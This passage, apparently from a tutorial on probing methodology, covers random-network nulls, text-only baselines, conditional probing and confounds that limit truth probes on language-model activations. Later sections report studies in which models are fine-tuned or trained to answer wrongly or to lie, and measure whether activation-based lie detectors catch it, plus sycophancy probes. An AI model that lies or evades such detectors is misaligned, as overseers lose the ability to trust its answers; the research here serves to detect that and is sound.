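Each token adds a fixed amount, w · e_t, to the probe's score every time it occurs. So the probe is a word-counting classifier with one weight per token, and it can learn useful weights even though the embeddings are random. If film reviews containing "awful" are usually negative, the probe can give "awful" a negative weight. Random layers on top of the embeddings distort this information but rarely destroy it.

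Truth often depends on combinations of words, which a sum of word weights cannot express. For example, pairing "salmon" and "eagle" with "fish" and "bird" gives four statements. To classify all four correctly, a classifier must score salmon + fish and eagle + bird above its threshold, and salmon + bird and eagle + fish below it. But the two true statements contain the same four words as the two false ones, so each pair has the same total score, and the classifier must get at least one statement wrong. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) uses this argument to prove that no linear probe can separate true from false statements in a simplified one-layer language model, unless the model includes layer normalization, a step that rescales each activation. The proof doesn't cover the random layers of a real architecture, because they are not purely additive, but it suggests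 that untrained networks will do best on properties that follow from single words.

### What each randomized network keeps

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends comparing a trained network with randomized versions of itself, and lists several ways to make them. Each keeps something different:

| Null network | What it keeps | What a higher score from the trained model suggests |
|---|---|---|
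| All weights random | Architecture and input tokens | Training improved the activations somewhere |
| Only the layers random | Learned embeddings | Trained layers do better than random ones on the same embeddings |
| One block of layers random | All other trained weights | The result depends on that block |
| Partly trained checkpoint | Everything learned up to that step | Later training improved the activations |

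The researcher draws several randomized networks, trains a probe on each, and ranks the trained model's probe score among the resulting scores to get a p-value, as in a permutation test. This takes more computation than shuffling labels because each draw requires running a new network over every statement.

The paper also lists random rotations of the activations, but these are useless as a null for a linear probe retrained on the rotated activations. If w is the original probe's weight vector, h is an activation and R is a rotation, then (Rw) · (Rh) = w · h, so the retrained probe can reproduce the old scores exactly. A rotation can test a claim about individual numbers in the activation, or about a direction fixed in advance.

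### Sentiment, grammar and place names

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to three probing tasks, with 100 randomized networks for each. In the first task, probes used the activations of BERT, a language model from 2018, to predict whether a film review was positive or negative. The activations were averaged over all tokens, and the probes were evaluated with ten-fold cross-validation on 1,000 sentences. They beat guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the pretrained network from the reinitialized ones at any layer.

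BERT's training is of some use for detecting sentiment, because the pretrained network's advantage over the random network grew in the later layers. But positive and negative reviews use different words, and averaging over tokens preserves information about those words even in a random network. Comparing the pretrained network only with guessing therefore attributes to training some accuracy that comes from the words themselves.

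The second task was part-of-speech tagging on 500 sentences, and only the middle layers of the pretrained network scored significantly above the randomized ones. The other layers may still contain plenty of information about grammar. Most words usually take the same tag wherever they appear, so a probe can often predict the tag from the token alone, and information about the token survives a pass through random layers.

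In the third task, the probe predicted the latitude and longitude of places from their names, using the small model Pythia-160M. The null networks kept the learned embeddings and randomized only the layers. The score was R², the share of the variation in coordinates that the predictions account for, which is 0 for a probe that always predicts the average location. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45. Random layers lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, and the trained layers did significantly better than the random ones.

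Random layers damage the information, so a probe on trained layers may score higher only because those layers did less damage. To show that later layers add geographical information, the probe must also score above 0.45. More generally, a trained network can differ from a random one in ways unrelated to the property under study, such as how well it preserves each word's identity.

### A truth probe on a randomized Llama

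In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), Bao, Zhang and colleagues report the most direct test of this kind for truth. They randomized all the weights of Llama-3.1-8B and recorded layer-12 activations for one dataset, animal_class, a set of statements about what kind of animal something is. They trained four types of probe on 70 percent of the statements and tested them on the rest. The AUROCs were 0.50 for logistic regression, 0.50 for a support vector machine, 0.52 for a small neural network and 0.58 for difference-in-means. With the pretrained weights, all four scored 1.0.

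Bao and colleagues concluded that simple probes cannot create a truth direction on their own and that pretraining produces it. That conclusion is hard to dispute for this dataset. Ranking the trained network against a single randomized one cannot give a p-value below 1/2, but variation between random networks could not plausibly explain a gap of 0.42. The randomized network's 0.58 is also unremarkable if the test set was small. With 50 test statements, it would be only about one standard deviation above guessing.

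The result is less general than its wording suggests. Whether "the salmon is a fish" is true depends on a combination of words, and an untrained network should do badly on statements like that. But a randomized Llama might score far above chance on comparisons of numbers, where the wording determines the label, if its activations preserve which number came first.

Two other choices favoured the pretrained model. Bao and colleagues picked layer 12 because it separated true from false statements best in the pretrained network, but a randomized network may have a different best layer. They also probed only the final token. In an untrained network, that token starts with the same embedding in every statement that ends in a full stop, and information about the other words reaches it only through random attention. The BERT probes averaged over all tokens, which made it much easier for a random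 network to do well. A stronger version of the truth test would use several random networks, search each for its best layer, and include datasets with obvious word cues.

### Partly trained checkpoints

Some developers publish copies of a model saved at intervals during training, which researchers can use as less artificial null networks. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* probed 15 checkpoints of Pythia-6.9B. The inputs were strings of four factual statements in which the ones before the last were either all true or all false, and the probe had to tell which. The table shows some of the results, along with how often the model could complete a fact correctly:

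| Training step | Probe AUROC | Facts completed correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.38 | 0% |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.59 | 24% |
| 20,000 | 0.75 | 66% |
| 143,000 | 0.83 | 88% |

The probe improved as the model learned facts, which we would expect if the probe relies on the model's knowledge. But small differences between checkpoints mean little, because late in training the AUROC fell from 0.84 to 0.78 within 10,000 steps and then recovered.

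An early checkpoint is a stricter null than a random network because it has learned something about individual words. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, probed 37 checkpoints of OLMo-2 1B for moral content. In one dataset, the sentences in each pair differed by one loaded word, as in "She betrayed the woman" and "She greeted the woman". Probes began to work on these pairs after 1,000 steps and averaged about 95 percent accuracy by step 4,000. A second dataset used milder words whose moral significance depends on the rest of the sentence, such as lying to one's parents to "protect" or "humiliate" a brother. Probes began to work on this dataset only after about 5,000 steps.

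Reblitz-Richardson interprets the early success as a sign of how quickly loaded vocabulary becomes separable, and doesn't treat the order of the two dates as proof that the model combines words. Even in the second dataset, a word-counting classifier was 63 percent accurate on pairs it wasn't trained on, although the choice of sign raises this figure slightly. The main evidence that the model combines words therefore came from testing probes on a type of sentence that shared almost no distinguishing words with the training data.

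### Floors, ceilings and headroom

A word-counting classifier needs no network, so it takes less compute than a random network, and it is often a stronger baseline. The usual version uses TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), which counts how often each word occurs in a text and gives rare words more weight than common ones. A logistic regression then learns how each word predicts the label. Counting pairs of adjacent words, or short sequences of characters, adds some information about word order and spelling. The researcher trains this classifier on the probe's training statements and tests it on the probe's test statements.

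*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) treats a probe as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it beats the strongest text-only baseline, and reports the difference in percentage points. Its baselines use word counts and other features such as the question's length, the number of capitalized words and whether the question mentions a year.

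Garg gives a more general scheme. The researcher first declares some restricted information, such as the wording of the statements. The floor is the best score that this information supports, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input supports. The distance between them is the headroom, and the normalized score is the share of it that the probe recovers:

normalized score = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

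With a ceiling of 100 percent, a probe with 80 percent accuracy recovers 60 percent of the headroom above a floor of 50 percent, but only 20 percent above a floor of 75 percent. A probe can score below the floor, but a score at or below it is no evidence of anything beyond the restricted information.

A probe's score cannot reveal much about a model, however good the model's representations are, when there is little or no gap between the baseline score and the best achievable score. This happens when the wording settles the label, because the baseline can then score as well as any probe. It also happens when nothing available settles the label, as in a set of statements about next year's weather, because no probe can then beat the baseline.

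For truth datasets, Garg sets the ceiling to 100 percent, since the text and facts about the world together determine whether a statement is true. This assumption can only lower a positive normalized score. It also means a low score may reflect facts the model never learned. Underestimating the floor raises the score, so the normalized scores are approximate.

### What wording reveals in the truth datasets

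Garg computed floors for the datasets that Marks and Tegmark used, giving several types of classifier the words, word pairs and character sequences of each statement. A validation split decided which type to use. The accuracies on held-out statements from the same dataset were:

| Dataset | Accuracy from wording | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| larger_than | 99% | 97–100% |
| smaller_than | 97% | 96–99% |
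| sp_en_trans | 65% | 52–76% |
| common_claim | 62% | 59–65% |
| companies | 53% | 46–59% |
| counterfact | 53% | 52–54% |
| neg_sp_en_trans | 49% | 38–62% |
| cities | 46% | 40–52% |
| neg_cities | 45% | 39–50% |

The two number datasets are easy because their labels, unlike those of the salmon and eagle statements, follow from a sum of word weights. If each number's weight is its value when it comes first and minus its value when it comes second, "Seventy-two is larger than fifty-eight" scores 72 − 58 = 14, and a larger_than statement is true exactly when its score is positive. Word pairs such as "than fifty" identify which number came second. A probe trained and tested on larger_than can therefore reach 99 percent accuracy without showing that the model contributed anything.

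Most of the other floors are near 50 percent, but the floor for common_claim, a collection of varied claims, is 62 percent. A probe with 65 percent accuracy on that dataset would be 15 points above guessing but only 3 points above the floor.

To test transfer between datasets, Garg gave the text classifier the same training and test sets as the probes. After training on the two number datasets, the classifier was 49 percent accurate on Spanish translations and the published probes were 97 percent accurate, which gives a normalized score of (97 − 49)/(100 − 49) = 0.94. After training on cities and neg_cities, the classifier was 50 percent accurate on negated translations, while the two models' probes were 96 and 99 percent accurate.

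This is strong evidence that the probes did not succeed through wording common to both datasets. But the transfer floor is easy to beat, because a classifier trained on number words has learned nothing about Spanish vocabulary and can hardly do better than guess. The target dataset may also have cues of its own, which a text classifier trained on the translations themselves could learn. That classifier reached 65 percent, far below the probes' 97 percent.

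Some transfer floors are far below chance because wording that goes with true statements in one dataset goes with false ones in the other. The text classifier trained on larger_than got every statement in smaller_than wrong. The probe on the 13-billion-parameter model was right on only 7 percent, and the wording is enough to explain its reversal.

The floor for transfer from cities to neg_cities was 35 percent, because the chosen classifier had memorized some pairs of cities and countries, and neg_cities repeats every pair with the opposite label. The normalized score makes no sense when the floor is well below chance. The probe on the 70-billion-parameter model scored 37 percent on this transfer, which is worse than guessing, but its normalized score would be positive, at 0.03. Garg therefore compares probes directly with both the floor and the chance level in such cases.

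### Published probes that do not beat the text

The largest correction in Garg's analysis is to probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat. Chen and colleagues reported accuracies of 94 to 98 percent as evidence that the model builds an internal representation of its user. A classifier given only the text of the same conversations reached 92 to 98 percent, and each probe's accuracy fell within the 95 percent interval for this text-only baseline.

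Language models wrote the synthetic conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the text contained cues to that attribute by design. When Garg trained the text classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76 and 90 percent, which suggests that the classifier relied partly on the writing style of the model that produced the text. Llama-2-Chat may still represent its users' attributes, but testing this would require conversations that don't reveal them. Normalized scores are also unstable when there is so little room for improvement above the floor. For education, the probe and the floor differ by only about one point, but the normalized score is −0.24.

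A probe can score below the floor even when the network computes the property. Othello-GPT is a small network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe for whether each square is black, white or empty is 74 percent accurate, where chance is 46 percent. But a classifier that is given only which player placed a disc on each square, and ignores the rule that moves flip other discs, reaches 80 percent. If the labels are instead "mine", "theirs" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, a linear probe reaches 99 percent against a floor of 81 percent. The network does track the flips, but the first probe's score was not evidence of that.

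Text-only baselines have also narrowed claims about sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) trained TF-IDF classifiers on the text of the responses. For Gemma-3-12B, they reached AUROCs of 0.97 on factual questions and 0.91 on opinion questions, within 0.01 to 0.03 of the activation probes. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probes' AUROCs were 0.03 to 0.08 higher than the classifiers'. The paper concludes that the probes, particularly for Llama, capture some structure that is "not recoverable from text alone". That is too strong, because the activations are computed from text, and the gap shows only that this classifier did not recover the structure from word counts.

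In Yu and colleagues' study of responsibility and blame, probes beat shuffled labels in all five models, but they beat a TF-IDF classifier across most layers only in the three larger ones. For the two smallest models, with 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, beating shuffled labels is therefore weak evidence that the activations add information beyond the text itself.

### Conditional probing

Subtracting a text classifier's accuracy from a probe's can hide what the activations add. Imagine 100 statements, half of which contain a word that determines the label. A text classifier gets those 50 right and guesses on the rest, for an expected accuracy of 75 percent. Suppose the activations at some layer have lost the cue word but reveal the truth of the other 50 statements. A probe on those activations also has an expected accuracy of 75 percent, so the difference is zero, even though a classifier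 that used both the text and the activations would score 100 percent.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, proposed measuring the second quantity. The researcher trains one classifier on the baseline features B alone and another on B together with the activations H, then computes

conditional gain = score(B and H) − score(B).

In the example, the gain is 100 − 75 = 25 points. The activations lose nothing for lacking what the baseline already supplies.

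The paper also gives a definition of the ease of extraction that Pimentel and colleagues had left open. Mutual information cannot distinguish a document from its encrypted version, because it allows for unlimited work, including breaking the code. Hewitt and colleagues instead fix a family V of classifiers, such as linear ones, and define the information that H adds to B about a label Y as

I_V(H → Y | B) = H_V(Y | B) − H_V(Y | B, H).

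Here H_V is the lowest cross-entropy that any classifier in the family can reach. Computation can increase this kind of information by putting a property into a form the chosen classifiers can use. A language model does this if a linear classifier can read truth from its activations but not from the input text.

Conditional probing helped settle whether ELMo's first layer represents grammar better than its second or only makes words easier to identify, a question Hewitt and Liang's control tasks had left open. When the baseline was simply subtracted, the first layer led by 0.04 bits on a coarse set of part-of-speech tags (0.20 against 0.16). After conditioning on ELMo's word layer, the lead was 0.02 bits (0.22 against 0.20), so about half of the original lead came from information about the word itself. In RoBERTa, a later model with 12 layers, the only part-of-speech information that decayed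 in the later layers was the part already available from the word layer, though all of it had seemed to decay.

Garg adds that conditional gains should be divided by the headroom before they are compared across datasets. In a network trained to combine the results of simulated studies, a change in the data cut the gain from 0.58 to 0.31, but the headroom also shrank, from 0.62 to 0.33. The network recovered about 95 percent of the headroom both times, so the smaller gain doesn't indicate that its representation had become much worse.

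On a small truth dataset, a classifier that combines thousands of word features with 4,096 activation values can easily overfit, and it may score lower than one that uses the text alone. A simpler classifier takes two inputs, the text classifier's score and the probe's score. Both scores must come from cross-validation within the training set, because scores on statements used to fit the text classifier or the probe would be misleadingly good.

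### A paired comparison in the running example

Suppose the researcher in the running example trains a TF-IDF classifier on the same 100 training statements, and it gets 60 of the 100 held-out statements right. The probe got 64. Because both classified the same statements, the researcher can compare them one statement at a time:

| | Text classifier right | Text classifier wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 48 | 16 |
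| Probe wrong | 12 | 24 |

The 72 statements on which both were right or both were wrong do not favour either classifier. The comparison depends on the other 28, known as discordant items. If the two are equally accurate, each discordant item is as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 16 to 12, in either direction, is

p = 2 × [C(28, 16) + C(28, 17) + … + C(28, 28)] / 2²⁸ ≈ 0.57.

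This is the exact form of McNemar's test. The 4-point lead is compatible with no difference, since its 95 percent confidence interval runs from about −6 to +14 points. If the proportions stayed the same, the researcher would need roughly 700 test statements for the lead to be significant at the 5 percent level.

The p-value depends on how many statements the classifiers disagree on, as well as on the size of the lead. If they had disagreed on only six statements and the probe had been right on all six, a lead of 6 points would have given p = 0.03. Heavy overlap between the two is also evidence about what the probe detects. Two unrelated classifiers with accuracies of 64 and 60 percent would be both right or both wrong on about 53 of 100 statements, but these two are on 72. They may share cues, or some statements may be easy for any classifier.

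Even p = 0.57 favors the probe, because its 64 is the best result from 32 layers, while only one text classifier was tried. The test also assumes that the statements are independent and that both classifiers were fixed before testing. It is not valid for pooled cross-validation results, where the folds share training data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), which studies the detection of unsafe prompts, avoids that problem by adding a second evaluation after cross-validation. It trains each probe and text classifier once on all 450 original prompts, with the layer fixed, and tests them on an independent set. For AUROC, a paired comparison resamples the test statements and recomputes both scores each time.

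### How strong the text classifier should be

A weak classifier sets a low baseline, which makes any probe look impressive. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* tried single words, word pairs, character sequences and prompt length, and used the best of these, character sequences, as its baseline. A more sophisticated classifier is not always better. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (2026) sorted questions into six difficulty levels, where chance is 16.7 percent. Word counts gave 73 percent accuracy, but sentence embeddings, which come from a pretrained network, gave only 62 percent.

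A text-only classifier's score also depends on how much training data it gets. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), a TF-IDF classifier for toxic text had an AUROC of 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. A probe with an AUROC of 0.88 would beat the first score but not the second. Researchers should train the probe and the text classifier on the same examples when testing whether the activations make a property easier to learn. If the question is whether the wording could explain the probe's score at all, they should give the text classifier as many examples as possible.

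If a text classifier is strong enough, its accuracy no longer shows how much the wording alone gives away. A language model fine-tuned to classify statements has learned many facts about cities from its training data and could score close to 100 percent on the cities dataset. That would raise the text-only baseline to nearly the maximum score without showing that the truth probe relied on superficial cues. Even a classifier that uses only word counts can learn facts if the training statements repeat them. No classifier measures "the text alone", so a text-only baseline is a baseline for a specified kind of information.

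Garg recommends declaring that information before looking at the probe's scores and, where there is no single right choice, reporting several floors, each using richer information than the last. For Othello, the floor was 62 percent using the move number and the square's position, 66 percent with recent moves added, and 80 percent with every disc placement. The linear probe scored 74 percent, which is above the first two floors but below the third. For a truth dataset, the floors might use statement length, then single words, then word pairs, and finally embeddings learned from general text.

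## Properties that go with truth

A language model may compute properties that usually accompany truth but that text-only classifiers can't detect from the wording, such as whether a claim is plausible, whether most people believe it, whether the speaker agrees with it, or whether it is the expected answer. If one of these properties matches truth on nearly every statement in a dataset, a probe that detects it will pass every test described so far.

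A probe that detects common belief passes a permutation test for the same reason as a probe that detects the word "not". It also works on cities it has never seen, so splitting by entity doesn't lower its score. It beats probes on untrained networks, because a model has to learn from its training text what people believe. These baselines measure how well a probe could do by luck, by memorizing or by reading the wording, and a common-belief probe relies on none of these.

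Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, list properties that a probe could track instead of truth on ordinary datasets, including "true and contains no negation", "true and can be easily verified online" and "accepted by the scientific community". They argue that labelled data make this problem hard to avoid, because researchers must leave out debatable statements, such as "France is hexagonal", to label the data correctly, and the remaining statements tend to be verifiable and widely believed. Labelling mistakes can also make a probe for one of these other properties score higher than a truth probe. For example, one popular dataset includes the statement that humans have five senses, which most people believe but is not clearly true. If the dataset labels it true, a common-belief probe will match the label and a perfect truth probe may not.

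### Truth and likelihood in a two-by-two design

To separate truth from a rival property, a researcher needs statements on which the two disagree. Suppose the rival is likelihood, meaning how expected a statement is as a piece of text. A training set contains 500 true, likely statements and 500 false, unlikely ones. The resulting probe detects only likelihood, and classifies it correctly 90 percent of the time. The table shows how often this probe would be right about truth:

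| | Likely | Unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| True | 90% ("Paris is the capital of France") | 10% ("Bananas are berries") |
| False | 10% ("Sydney is the capital of Australia") | 90% ("Paris is the capital of Peru") |

On new statements like those in the training set, the probe scores 90 percent. In the two conflicting cells, it is right about truth only when it is wrong about likelihood, so it scores 10 percent. If truth and likelihood agree on a share c of the test statements, and the probe classifies likelihood correctly with probability q, its accuracy on truth is

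accuracy = c × q + (1 − c) × (1 − q).

With 5 percent conflicting statements, the overall accuracy is still 86 percent. Researchers therefore need to report the conflicting cells separately.

A real probe may respond to both properties. Suppose the activations have a truth component, which is +a for true statements and −a for false ones, and a likelihood component at right angles to it, which is +b for likely statements and −b for unlikely ones. If the two properties agree on a share c of the training statements, and each is balanced, the difference-in-means direction is (2a, 2b(2c − 1)). A true but unlikely statement then scores

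2a² − 2b²(2c − 1).

With c = 0.9, this is negative whenever b is more than about 1.12 times a. The probe is then wrong in the conflicting cells even though the activations represent truth. A score below chance there counts against the probe, but doesn't show that the model lacks a representation of truth. With c = 0.5, the likelihood term disappears and the probe's direction depends only on truth.

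A researcher can also train a probe on the rival property and test it on truth. The training data must hold truth constant, for example by using only false statements, half of them likely. If truth and likelihood coincided in the training data, both probes would be trained on the same labels and come out identical. Marks and Tegmark trained probes on non-factual text that ended in either a likely or an unlikely word. These probes did better than chance on the cities dataset, where true statements are also likelier, but did poorly on most others, including negated statements, where the true version is often less likely. Likelihood alone therefore doesn't explain the success of their truth probes. A low score on truth is informative only if the rival probe detects its own property well in the test data.

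In the running example, suppose likelihood agrees with truth on 80 of the 100 held-out statements, and the probe gets 60 of those right but only 4 of the 20 conflicting ones. Its overall accuracy of 64 percent combines 75 percent on the statements where likelihood and truth agree with 20 percent on those where they conflict. Guessing would get 4 or fewer of 20 right with a probability of 0.006, so the probe is probably following likelihood. Choosing the best layer can't explain the low score on the conflicting statements, because that choice favours layers with more correct answers on both kinds of statement.

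### Negation as a ready-made conflict

Negation is an easy way to write statements whose truth value conflicts with how strongly their words are associated. "A robin is not a bird" is false, but it contains the same two closely associated words as the true statement "A robin is a bird."

Brain recordings show that an expected word can make a sentence false. The N400 is an electrical brain response, about 400 milliseconds after a word, that is stronger when the word is unexpected. According to *What BERT is not* (2019), a 1983 experiment by Fischler and colleagues found that the N400 was weaker for true endings than for false ones in affirmative sentences, but was weaker for the false ending "bird" after "A robin is not a". A decoder trained on this response to affirmative sentences would seem to detect truth, but would give the wrong answers for sentences with "not".

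Levinstein and Herrmann found similar failures in language models. They rebuilt probes that Azaria and Mitchell had introduced in 2023, which are small neural networks with three hidden layers, and trained them on activations from LLaMA-30B. The training data covered several topics, and the test data a topic left out of training, either scientific facts or companies. They then tested the probes on negated statements about the same topic. In a further test, they added to the training data the affirmative versions of the test statements, along with negated statements from the other topic. The accuracies, for the best of ten probes in each case, were:

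| Test statements | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 81% | 82% | 83% |
| Negated facts | 37% | 37% | 41% |
| Negated facts, extra training data | 60% | 57% | 53% |
| Companies | 74% | 77% | 72% |
| Negated companies | 43% | 46% | 56% |
| Negated companies, extra training data | 60% | 63% | 57% |

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the original probes had probably learned something that goes with truth only in the training data. The table supports this, but it doesn't fit a probe that ignores "not". Such a probe would classify a negated statement correctly exactly when it misclassified the original, so its accuracy would fall from 82 percent on facts to about 18 percent on their negations, well below the observed 37 percent. The probes may have combined truth with a rival property. Alternatively, the word "not" may have shifted all the scores in one direction,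 which pulls accuracy towards 50 percent. AUROC would have helped distinguish these explanations because such shifts don't affect it.

### What probes find without labels

CCS doesn't use human labels, so labelling mistakes cannot affect it. But properties other than truth can also meet its consistency requirement. Levinstein and Herrmann point out that the probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and its opposite, "false or not commonly believed", also add up to one.

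Levinstein and Herrmann also trained CCS probes on pairs of simple statements and their negations. Accuracy was between 50 and 57 percent, where 50 is the minimum because the probe's sign is chosen to give the higher accuracy. At layer 56, a probe had a loss of only 0.003 but gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, whether or not they were true. It had learned to detect "not", although they had normalized the two groups of activations separately to prevent this. This probe had a hidden layer. A linear probe could hardly have separated the groups so cleanly, because normalization gives both the same average score along every direction.

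Farquhar and colleagues proved that any yes-or-no property can minimize the CCS loss. They also planted rival properties in prompts to see which one the probes would find. In their first experiment, they gave the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla film reviews, each followed by a statement that the review's sentiment was positive or negative. The correct answer was the review's actual sentiment. They added "Banana" to the end of half the prompts and "Shed" to the rest, at random. CCS and two other unsupervised methods fell to 50 percent accuracy on sentiment. Many of the 50 CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting weights, identified the added word with 100 percent accuracy.

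The added word had an effect even though both versions of a review end in it, which should make it cancel when CCS compares them. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) offers a possible explanation. If the model represents combinations such as "positive followed by Banana", the difference between the positive and negative versions depends on which word follows, so subtracting one from the other doesn't remove the word's effect.

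A more realistic experiment replaced the random word with an opinion. The prompt described Alice as an expert whom everyone copies, then included a randomly chosen statement that she thought the review was positive or negative. The unsupervised probes predicted Alice's opinion but not the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues admit that the probes may have detected only whether the word "positive" or "negative" after Alice's name matched the one at the end of the prompt, rather than an opinion. In a model fine-tuned to follow instructions, the result was similarly clear only when Alice repeated her opinion several times.

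In another experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts correctly except those about companies, which she misclassified because she disliked capitalism. It did not include her opinion on the test item. On new texts about companies, almost half of the CCS probes gave the wrong answer Alice would have given, while the other unsupervised methods stayed accurate. Laurito and colleagues tried to reproduce this result on three other models and could not, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments with planted words and stated opinions.

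Logistic regression with correct labels worked well in all these experiments, so the activations still carried the right answer. The unsupervised methods failed to select the right property. Laurito and colleagues partly fixed this by grouping similar pairs of activations and normalizing each group separately, which removes differences between the groups. With random words added, this raised CCS accuracy on Mistral-7B from 53 to 77 percent, compared with 94 percent for logistic regression. They note that the method can't distinguish what the model knows from what it represents a character as knowing.

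### Models trained to answer wrongly

A model's own output also matches the truth wherever the model answers correctly, so a probe trained on such cases could learn either "this is true" or "the model will say this is true". Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned eight models for each of 12 datasets to answer correctly for "Alice" and wrongly for "Bob", so that the output and the truth differ for Bob. Bob's mistakes follow a rule. For example, he accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, and he judges whether a city is in the northern hemisphere by whether it is east of Greenwich.

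Mallen and colleagues trained probes on Alice's questions, where the truth and the output agree. They then measured AUROC on Bob's questions, using only those where Alice and Bob would answer differently. A score near 1 means the probe still follows the truth, and a score near 0 means it follows Bob's answers. Testing on all of Bob's questions would have made the two kinds of probe harder to tell apart, because both do well where Alice and Bob agree.

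Probes from the middle layers mostly followed the truth, while those from later layers sometimes followed the output. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89 percent of the gap in AUROC between the truthful and untruthful contexts. Mallen and colleagues chose the earliest layer that did almost as well as the best one on Alice's questions, to avoid the late layers without using any of Bob's data. CCS was less accurate, but it rarely switched to following the output.

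This is good evidence that these probes did not merely predict the output. However, probes trained on Bob's answers also matched Bob's rule when tested on Alice's questions. The models therefore seem to also represent the property behind Bob's mistakes in both contexts, and the training labels determine which property a probe finds. The design also leaves other alternatives to truth untested, such as common belief, because the correct answer to a question about a city's hemisphere is also the commonly believed one.

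A newer paper, *Did You Lie?*, sets up a more elaborate conflict by training 13 reasoning models to lie and using their written reasoning as evidence of what they believe. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that four lie detectors, two of them activation probes, improved with model capability across 31 models that were only prompted to lie. On the 13 trained models, both probes and a classifier based on output probabilities did much worse. Only a judge that reads the written reasoning still did well, with 82 percent balanced accuracy, partly because the same reasoning had been used to verify the beliefs. A probe that works on prompted lies may therefore depend on something the prompt introduces.

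### Truth directions across logical forms and tasks

The experiments on negation, planted opinions and Bob's answers date from 2023 and mostly used models that are now old. Later studies have examined why some probes still work on negated statements.

*Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024) describes two directions in the activations. The general direction separates true statements from false ones. The polarity-dependent direction does too, but the sides are reversed for negated statements. For statements that place a city in a country, the second direction therefore tracks whether the city is in that country, regardless of whether the statement contains "not". In a dataset with no negations, the polarity-dependent direction coincides with truth, and a difference-in-means probe learns the sum of the two directions. By the same algebra as for likelihood, this probe fails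 on negated statements if the polarity-dependent component is stronger. A classifier designed to separate the two directions distinguished simple true and false statements with 94 percent accuracy.

The share of truth-related variance that each direction accounts for changes with depth. Poulis and colleagues found that at layer 7 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the polarity-dependent direction accounted for about 38 percent of this variance and the general direction for about 10 percent. At layer 12, each accounted for about a third, and by the middle layers the general direction dominated. This explains why negation reversed their probes only in the early layers.

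Bao and colleagues attribute the differences to the models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six topics and counted a transfer as successful if the AUROC on the negated versions exceeded 0.5. The probes succeeded on none of the topics in Llama-2-7B, four in Llama-3.1-8B, five in Llama-3.1-70B and all six in the instruction-tuned version of the 70B model. Bao and colleagues therefore dispute Levinstein and Herrmann's explanation and argue that weaker models lack a consistent truth direction.

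The trend is plausible, but the criterion is weak. An uninformative probe would pass it on about half the topics, so failing on all six suggests that the probes were reversed rather than uninformative. Layer depth may also explain part of the result. Bao and colleagues probed Llama-3.1-8B at layer 12, where Poulis and colleagues found the two directions about equally strong in the instruction-tuned version. A deeper layer might have given better transfer from the same model.

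Bao and colleagues also found that, in Llama-3.1-8B, probes trained on simple statements transferred to statements joined by "and" or "or", to exam questions and to trivia. When they used a probe to filter the model's own trivia answers, 80 percent remained, and the share that were correct rose from 55 to 64 percent. A probe for how expected an answer is might achieve a similar gain, because answers that a model produces readily are more often correct. Bao and colleagues acknowledge that their probes probably capture an overlap between fact and widely held belief.

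A probe trained on easy statements can fail to transfer to harder ones. Poulis and colleagues trained a probe on statements such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille", which a model can judge by checking two facts without counting. At layer 25, this probe had an AUROC of only 0.57 on lists of five cities, while a probe trained on those longer lists reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained information about the truth of the longer statements, but the probe trained on the shorter ones detected little of it.

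Instructions also affect which direction a probe finds. Asking "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement produced a truth direction almost at right angles to the one found without the question. This alone doesn't establish that the directions represent different properties, because probes with orthogonal directions can still agree, as the CCS probes showed. But probes trained without the question lost accuracy at some layers when Poulis and colleagues tested them on activations from prompts that included it.

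### Context and unfamiliar wording

A statement can be true in the world or merely supported by the text before it. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested how probes respond to preceding sentences in four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. In one dataset, which describes pictures that the model cannot see, the sentence "Four children are playing in some water" supports the later claim "The children are wet".

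One study first measured how much a relevant premise changed the probability a probe gave to a later claim. It then replaced the premise with an unrelated sentence or random characters and divided the change this caused by the original effect. If a claim's probability is 0.5 by itself, 0.8 after a supporting premise and 0.65 after an unrelated sentence, the error is 0.15/0.3, or half. Relevant premises generally changed the probes' outputs, but irrelevant text often did too, by an amount that depended on the layer, the model and the data. An unrelated sentence doesn't change whether a claim is true, so the outputs depended on something besides truth.

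A probe that transfers to questions about a passage may be detecting whether the passage supports an answer, rather than whether the answer is true. Bao and colleagues found that probes trained on plain facts also identified correct answers to questions about an accompanying text. If the text is accurate, the correct answer is both true and supported by the text, so telling which property the probe detects would require a passage that contains false claims.

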